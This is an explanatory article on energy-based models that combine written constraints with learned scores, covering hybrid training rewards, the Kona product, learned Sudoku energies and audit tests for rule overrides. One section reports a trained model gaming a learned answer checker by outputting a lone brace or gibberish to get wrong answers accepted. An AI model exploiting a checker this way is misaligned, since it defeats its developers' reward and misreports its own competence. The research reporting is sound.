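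They make this manageable by using a polynomial for the density, with coefficients supplied by a network. Suppose a shift may end at any time in the two hours before its legal limit, so $y$ runs from −2 to 0, and the density is proportional to $\lambda_0+\lambda_1y+\lambda_2y^2$. Integrating each power of $y$ over that range gives

$$Z=2\lambda_0-2\lambda_1+\tfrac{8}{3}\lambda_2.$$

The numbers 2, −2 and 8/3 depend only on the permitted region, so a computer can calculate them once, before training, and reuse them for every input. That calculation takes more computation when the region is more complex, the polynomial has a higher degree or there are more dimensions. The method therefore suits a map with fixed buildings better than a hospital where leave requests change the permitted region every week.

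### Keeping the learned score within bounds

Some researchers train language models with rewards that combine rules and learned scores. These rewards grade the model's answers during training and are not used afterwards. Higher scores are better, and no energy is minimised at decision time, but designers still have to stop a learned score from outweighing a rule.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, describe a method called HERO for training models on mathematics. For each problem, the language model writes several answers. A rule-based verifier, a program that compares the final result with a reference answer, accepts or rejects each one. A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a score $s$. HERO then rescales the scores of the accepted and rejected answers separately. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

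$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}} & \text{if rejected,}\\[2ex] 1-\beta+2\beta\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}} & \text{if accepted,}\end{cases}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among answers with the same verdict.

With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, rejected answers receive between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the verifier rejects answers with scores of 1, 3 and 9 and accepts answers with scores of 2 and 6. The answer that scored 9 receives 0.05, and the one that scored 2 receives 0.95. In a plain average of the verdict and the raw score, they would receive 4.5 and 1.5, so the reward model would outvote the verifier. HERO's guarantee requires $\alpha+\beta<1$, because otherwise the two ranges can meet or overlap. Tao and colleagues use values of 0.05 and 0.1. HERO also multiplies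 the rewards by a weight that is larger for problems whose scores vary more, but all the answers to one problem share that weight, so their order doesn't change.

Tao and colleagues compared HERO with plain weighted sums, using a 4-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tests whose answers are easy or hard for a program to check.

| Training reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
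|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, rule weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, rule weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, rule weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without problem weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The 73.2 in the last column matches HERO's result on only one of the two hard-to-check tests, and HERO averaged 66.3 over both. If the weighted sums' figures are averages, HERO leads the best of them by about 5 points instead of 12. The version without problem weights is the fairest test of the rescaling, and it still beats every weighted sum on the easy-to-check tests.

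Training with the verifier alone gave 58.3 on those tests. The best weighted sum scored only slightly higher, and a sum with a rule weight of 0.9 scored below 58.3. If the sums used raw scores, the learned score could override the rule even at that weight, because an advantage of more than 9, multiplied by 0.1, exceeds the 0.9 that the rule contributes.

A designer could limit the residual of an energy function in a similar way. Rescaling the roster residuals to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.43 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The totals become 3.43, 2 and 1, so the scheduler picks C. If there are too many rosters to find the true minimum and maximum, the network could end in a function with a fixed range, such as a sigmoid. As long as that range is smaller than the smallest possible penalty, the residual can't cancel a penalty, even after retraining. In a week when no roster complies, the scheduler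 still returns one. The drawback is that the model fits any records in which people broke the rule less well. HERO's results are encouraging for this design but don't test it.

### When the learned part can reverse a rejection

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study a looser arrangement in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, also as a training reward for mathematics. Their hybrid verifier applies the rules first and sends only the rejected answers to a language model, so the learned part can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance.

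A good reason to allow this is that rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers in an unfamiliar format, such as 180 minutes instead of 3 hours, although they are almost always right when they accept an answer. In these tests they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and the problem grew as the models writing the answers became stronger. On general science questions, one widely used verifier accepted only 47% of correct answers.

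The trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when a small, off-the-shelf language model checked the rejections, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the checker to judge answers more accurately. On a fixed set of rejected answers, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were correct more often.

This better checker did worse when used in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward it gave rose sharply, while the reward from a reference judge, GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to get wrong answers accepted by writing a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish. Its accuracy then collapsed, and even its best version averaged only 55.6%.

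A search for low energy poses the same danger, so a checker's average accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show whether it's safe to let it overturn a rule. The model in training didn't exploit the off-the-shelf checker, but in a separate test, empty symbols fooled that checker in 23.6% of cases. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to exploit this. A different checker, which gives a verdict without writing out reasoning first, was fooled in only 0.2% of cases, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's throughout training. So a learned part that can overturn a rule doesn't always fail, but its safety depends on how hard it is for the search to fool it.

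HERO would have limited the damage, because a rejected brace always earns less than an accepted answer to the same problem. But if a correct answer is rejected for its unusual format, HERO can rank it above other rejected answers but never above an accepted one.

### Attribution when constraints are hard

If the constraints are hard, every remaining answer has zero violation, so the margin between any two of them comes entirely from the learned residual. A report that splits the margin by term would show a contribution of 0 from the constraints every week, even when they had excluded almost every roster.

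The residual ranks the permitted answers, and a constraint matters to a decision only if removing it changes the choice. When both rules are hard, the scheduler picks C. Without the rest rule it would pick B, and without the coverage rule it would pick A, so both rules matter. Removing the rest rule reduces the lowest available residual by 3.5, and removing the coverage rule reduces it by 2. These reductions measure how much each rule affects the result. If another compliant roster had a residual of 0.2, removing either rule would not change the choice. Removing rules one at a time can also miss their joint influence, because a roster that breaks two rules stays excluded until both are gone.

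This test relies on the residual's values for rosters that the scheduler could never have picked, and those values depend on how the network was trained. This is less of a problem with soft constraints.

EnerGNN's network trains on answers that violate constraints, with energy targets that rise with the size of the violation. Its main loss also sets a target probability of zero for every such answer. Suppose similar training had taught the scheduler's network to avoid B because of the rest rule, raising B's residual from 0.5 to 4.5. The scheduler would then pick C with or without the rule, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the rule was irrelevant.

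However, the network doesn't learn the rules completely. When Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou tried to force the energy of every violating auction answer above that of every permitted one, the average gap rose from 0.20% to 3.96%. They kept the less strict training because the solver enforces the constraints anyway. Removing a constraint from EnerGNN could therefore change the choice or have no effect. Their tests without retraining don't show which is more common, because they only add constraints.

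The layer that Ahmed and colleagues propose has the opposite problem. Its training loss for a recorded answer $y$ is

$$-\log q(y\mid x)+\log\sum_{y'\text{ permitted}}q(y'\mid x).$$

No violating answer appears in this formula, so if $q$ were unrestricted, its relative values for violating answers could be anything without affecting the loss. Removing the constraint would let these values, which the data never determined, affect the choice. A changed choice would therefore be little evidence of what the records support.

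Attribution is most reliable for a constraint added after training, as in the facility closures. The network never learned from that constraint, so running the solver with and without it shows how the constraint changes the choices.

### What hard constraints cost

If three nurses are ill, there may be no roster that satisfies every rule. An integer program then returns no answer, and a probabilistic layer has $Z=0$, so it can't compute a probability. The hospital could make some rules soft, but the residual could then override them. A safer option is to search twice, first for the smallest total penalty that any roster can achieve, then for the lowest residual among the rosters with that penalty. This always returns a roster, and the residual can't increase the total penalty. The hospital still has to decide how many hours of lost rest are as bad as one uncovered slot.

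Hard constraints also enforce mistakes. If the network misclassifies an on-call hour as rest, the solver will apply the rule to the wrong number. If the rule is wrong, evidence in the residual cannot correct it. A 14% rejection rate for correct mathematical answers is serious. In the 2014 citation system, soft constraints gave better labels than hard ones.

Letting evidence outvote a rule makes the most sense when the rule is a fallible test of some fact. A verifier that rejects "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours" is wrong, and a good enough learned checker can correct it. A minimum rest period, however, sets what the hospital will allow. Past rosters can show that managers often broke it and that the ward coped, but not that the limit is false. For a rule like that, it seems better to make the constraint hard and let a named person grant exceptions than to let a residual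 trained on past rosters override it automatically.

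## What would show that a deployed model really follows its written constraints?

At least one company, the US start-up Logical Intelligence, now offers an energy-based model for work in which a broken constraint could damage equipment or lose a lot of money. It announced the model, Kona 1.0, in January 2026, with pilots planned in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors. The company said its systems work out what is allowed and then find "solutions that stay inside those boundaries", and it aimed them at industries that require certification and auditability. Its product page, *Kona 1.0*, says the model "enforces constraints" and "replaces trust with proof". *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reported that Kona keeps its outputs within certified boundaries, but not who certifies them.

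Very different models could be described as following written constraints. One could remove every forbidden answer before comparing energies, which guarantees compliance with any rule that code can check. Another could add hand-written penalties to a learned residual, forming a hybrid energy function in which the residual could override the penalties. A third could learn from examples to give forbidden answers high energy, but it would have no hand-written terms to audit.

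### What is public about Kona

The company's descriptions mostly suggest that the energy is learned. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) describes Kona as learning an energy in a continuous latent space, so it works on internal numbers instead of words. This energy can score a half-finished plan, and the company says the system can predict which constraint the plan violates. But a network's prediction can be wrong, whereas code that counts hours of rest checks the constraint directly.

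In February 2026, Logical Intelligence wrote in *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* that Kona "learns the constraint structure" of the puzzle. In a separate experiment, the company trained Kona on solutions with half the entries hidden and found that it still learned the rules. By August, the company's website described Kona as a latent reasoning model.

TWiT.tv's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of an interview with the company's Patrick Hillmann, gives another example. A customer supplies data on stable and unstable molecules, and Kona learns the rules from them. The summary also emphasises that the model always selects the answer with the lowest energy, so its results are repeatable. Repeatable results are not necessarily compliant, since the hospital's scheduler would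 also pick roster B every time.

None of this rules out hand-written terms. But Logical Intelligence's announcements don't include the energy formula, a list of its terms or the penalty weights, and they contain very little about the training data. The company doesn't appear to have published a technical report on Kona, and no independent test of it seems to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Kona has the hybrid form.

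There is more evidence for Aleph, the company's coding agent, which writes proofs that a machine can check. Logical Intelligence offered a white paper on Aleph in December 2025. In May, Logical Intelligence (2026) reported that Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a test of mathematical theorem proving, and that the creators of another benchmark had confirmed its score there. In the same announcement, the company still called Kona "forthcoming". A proof checker can reject a bad proof without information about how Aleph found it, so these results are not evidence about Kona's energy.

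### Why the Sudoku demonstration can't settle it

The main public evidence about Kona's performance is a demonstration on Logical Intelligence's *KONA 1.0 EBM*, where visitors can enter a Sudoku or load a hard one and compare Kona with large language models that aren't allowed to run code. After about a week, Kona had solved 96.2% of the puzzles, in 313 milliseconds on average. The language models together had solved 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, 6.9%.

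These figures measure performance, but they can't show whether a written rule overrides a learned preference or the reverse, because the two don't conflict in ordinary Sudoku. A proper puzzle has exactly one grid that fits the clues and the rules. An energy made only of written rules is lowest at that grid, and so is a good energy learned from correct grids. If Kona contained both, an engineer could remove either one without changing the answer.

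Kona's failures would be more informative. It had solved nearly 13,000 puzzles, so a success rate of 96.2% implies about 500 failures. If it returned grids with repeated digits, its constraints were not hard. If it ran out of time, the search was too slow. Some visitors may also have typed in puzzles with no solution. The company doesn't report how many failures were of each kind.

### Two energies learned from data

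Two papers from November 2026 show that a model can do very well at Sudoku without written rules in its energy. Both use Sudoku-Extreme, a public collection of hard puzzles with 422,786 in its test set.

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and valid altered copies of them. The network assigns an energy to internal numbers that represent its current guess. To solve a puzzle, the model starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the energy, adding a little noise. It stops when the energy is almost flat and decodes the numbers into a grid. It solved 99.4% of the puzzles with one attempt and 99.9% by choosing the lowest-energy result of five. People can't read a Sudoku rule from this energy, which scores the internal numbers rather than the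 finished grid.

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, used a much simpler energy, called CRAM. For a completed grid $x$, it is

$$E(x)=\sum_{i<j}K_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\sum_i B_i(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the digit in cell $i$. The table $K_{ij}$ gives a cost for every combination of digits in two cells, and $B_i$ gives a cost for each digit in one cell. All 263,169 costs start at zero, and nobody tells the model what a row, column or box is. Training takes a solved grid, considers changing one cell at a time, and adjusts the costs so that the correct digit has lower energy than the alternatives. An extra penalty sets a cost to exactly zero when the examples show no constraint between the two cells. The whole process takes 42 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

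In every training run, the model penalized equal digits in exactly 810 pairs of cells. These are the pairs that share a row, column or box, since each of the 81 cells shares one with 20 others and $81\times20/2=810$. Hoover and colleagues therefore claim that people can read the puzzle's constraints from the weights. The evidence for this is good, but nine digits in 810 pairs account for only 7,290 of the trained model's roughly 7,700 nonzero parameters. The rest are presumably penalties on single cells, which don't correspond to any rule of Sudoku.

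CRAM solved 99.996% of the test puzzles. In three runs over the test set, 51 of 1,238,358 searches ran out of time and none stopped at a wrong grid. Hoover and colleagues then wrote the rules in by hand, with a penalty of 1 for each pair of equal digits that share a row, column or box, and this version solved every puzzle. From these scores alone, an auditor couldn't tell which energy people had written and which the model had learned. Kona's score of 96.2%, on different puzzles, doesn't show what was written and what was learned either.

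Even when a model's energy terms are readable, an auditor also needs to know how the model searches. CRAM also solved every test maze in a set where each maze has only one route. Yet on every maze used during development, an empty board with no route marked had lower energy than the correct answer. CRAM finds the route because its search starts with every open cell marked, removes dead ends one at a time, and stops when no single change lowers the energy. An exact solver would find a lower-energy answer and get the maze wrong.

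### A record of each decision

The tests below are a synthesis of the evidence so far, not an established audit procedure, and are meant for a model with written terms and a learned residual. An auditor should first run separate code that checks every answer for violations, which can be done without access to the energy. This check can't distinguish an override from a failed search or from a week when no compliant roster existed. It can catch a bypass only if the code uses better information than the model does.

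To distinguish these cases, the auditor needs a record of each term's energy for the chosen answer and for the best answer that satisfies every constraint, along with the facts behind each violation. For roster B, the record might look like this.

| | Chosen roster (B) | Best compliant roster (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest rest | 22:00 to 08:00 | 22:00 to 09:00 |
| Hours missing out of 11 | 1 | 0 |
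| Rest penalty | 2 | 0 |
| Coverage penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Learned residual | 0.5 | 4 |
| Total energy | 2.5 | 4 |

C's higher total confirms the override; a lower total would have suggested that the search had failed. The auditor can also recalculate the missing hour from the shift times to check whether the rest estimator is faulty. Rerunning some decisions from the saved inputs would show whether the search used the recorded energies, but this requires the record to include the penalty weights, network version and search settings as well.

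The record won't reveal a bypass if the facts were wrong before they reached the scheduler, for example if someone entered an on-call hour as rest. It also won't show harms that no rule covers. The size of the residual may partly reflect the penalties used in training.

Sudokus made from images of handwritten digits show why the original facts matter. *Casper* (2026) describes a layer that enforces constraints on another model's output, and the researchers added it to an existing system for these puzzles. In that system, one network reads the clues and a second model fills in the grid. The added layer then enforces the rule against repeated digits in each row, column and box. If the first network misreads a clue, the finished grid can obey every rule and still solve a different puzzle. The researchers reported a recovery rate of almost 95% for these reading errors, measured separately from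 the accuracy of the final answers. They needed the true digits to calculate that rate, so a log of the network's readings wouldn't be enough.

### A planted override

An audit that finds no override is useful only if its method would have detected one. The auditor can check this by building a test model with a known fault. The hand-written Sudoku energy is a convenient place to start because all its penalties are public.

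Suppose a term standing in for the learned residual subtracts 5 from the energy of any grid with a 5 in the top left cell. The puzzle's only solution has a 3 in that cell, and the cell isn't a clue. Changing the 3 to a 5 creates two or three pairs of equal digits that share a row, column or box. At a penalty weight of 1, the changed grid has an energy of −3 or −2. The true solution has an energy of 0, so the lowest-energy grid must be an override. Above a weight of 5, an override is impossible, because every grid with a 5 in that cell breaks at least one rule and so has positive energy.

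An audit method doesn't work if it finds nothing at a weight of 1, or if it reports an override at a weight of 6, where any invalid grid must come from a failed search. If the log is complete and the search is exact, subtraction is enough to find the planted override. The test is therefore most useful for finding practical faults, such as a log that leaves out a term or a second search that fails to find the compliant answer.

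The auditor should also plant bypasses, for example by making a digit reader mistake some 5s for 3s. The margin by term would catch the planted override but miss this fault, and the test would reveal that gap. If the method catches all 59 of 59 independently planted faults, that result supports a miss rate below 5% for faults of that kind, at 95% confidence. It wouldn't show that the method can catch faults nobody thought to plant. A real network may also spread a preference over many features, which makes it harder to recognise than a single discount of 5. Because the test checks the audit method, passing it is no evidence that the deployed model is free of overrides.

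### A change of penalty weight

A written term could also appear in every report yet have no influence on the search. To detect this, the auditor can change the penalty weight after training, leave the residual alone, and check whether the decision changes as predicted. With the three rosters, the scheduler should still pick B at a rest weight of 3.4 and switch to C at 3.6. If it doesn't switch, the rest rule may not be part of the energy the model minimises, the record may be wrong, or the search may have failed.

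The prediction has to specify the new answer. Raising one penalty can move the scheduler to a roster that breaks a different rule, and an auditor who checked only for "a change" would count that as a success. A correct prediction shows only that the term influences the answer and that its recorded size is right, not that its usual weight is high enough. The test also misses every bypass, and retraining the network after the change would invalidate the result.

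A customer in a Kona pilot could run this test without seeing the network, provided Kona uses hand-written terms with adjustable weights. If it has no such weights, the customer should ask whether its constraints are hard or learned.

For a learned energy with readable costs, the auditor can edit the costs instead. In CRAM, 162 of the 810 pairs of cells share a box but neither a row nor a column. If the auditor sets the costs for those pairs to zero, the model should return grids with correct rows and columns but often with repeated digits in the boxes. This would test whether people have read the costs correctly.

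*The Lagrangian Brain*, a third paper from November 2026, reports an experiment that changed the constraints after training. Its model derives its rules from counts over solved puzzles. The researchers tested it on 200 X-Sudokus, which also forbid repeated digits on the two main diagonals. The model solved none of them with the standard rules alone, but solved all 200 with diagonal rules learned separately from other grids. EnerGNN's facility closures also changed the constraints after training, and its solver enforced them on top of a learned energy. Neither experiment tested whether a learned residual could outweigh a soft penalty.

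### Cases unlike the training data

A residual that learned from compliant rosters may favour compliance by itself, so the model can appear to follow a rule even when the penalty for breaking it is too small. The auditor therefore needs cases in which following the usual pattern would break the rule. For the hospital, these might include a new ward, a flu outbreak, or a week in which the cheapest roster would shorten somebody's rest. They can reveal a penalty that is too weak for unfamiliar answers, or reasoning shortcuts that gave the right results on familiar ones.

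Learned rules can also hold by coincidence. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, 100 solved grids were enough to learn all 243 regularities the model needed from them, but 72,306 of the exclusions counted from the same grids were due to chance. A model that enforced those exclusions would accept every grid it had learned from but could reject a correct new one.

In Hoover and colleagues' tests, CRAM solved every maze with a single route but none of the harder mazes, which contain loops. Removing dead ends doesn't determine which way to go around a loop, because that depends on the distance to the goal, and CRAM has nowhere to store distances. Adding a hidden layer for them raised the score to 99.9%. Someone who understood what the original model penalizes could have predicted the failure without testing it on mazes with loops.

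Most residuals are too complicated for that kind of prediction, so the auditor has to choose test cases without knowing where the model will fail. The auditor can search for inputs that make a violating answer's energy as low as possible relative to that of the best compliant answer. But that search depends on the recorded violations. To find a bypass, therefore, someone who knows why the hospital wrote the rule still has to inspect rosters that the software counts as compliant.
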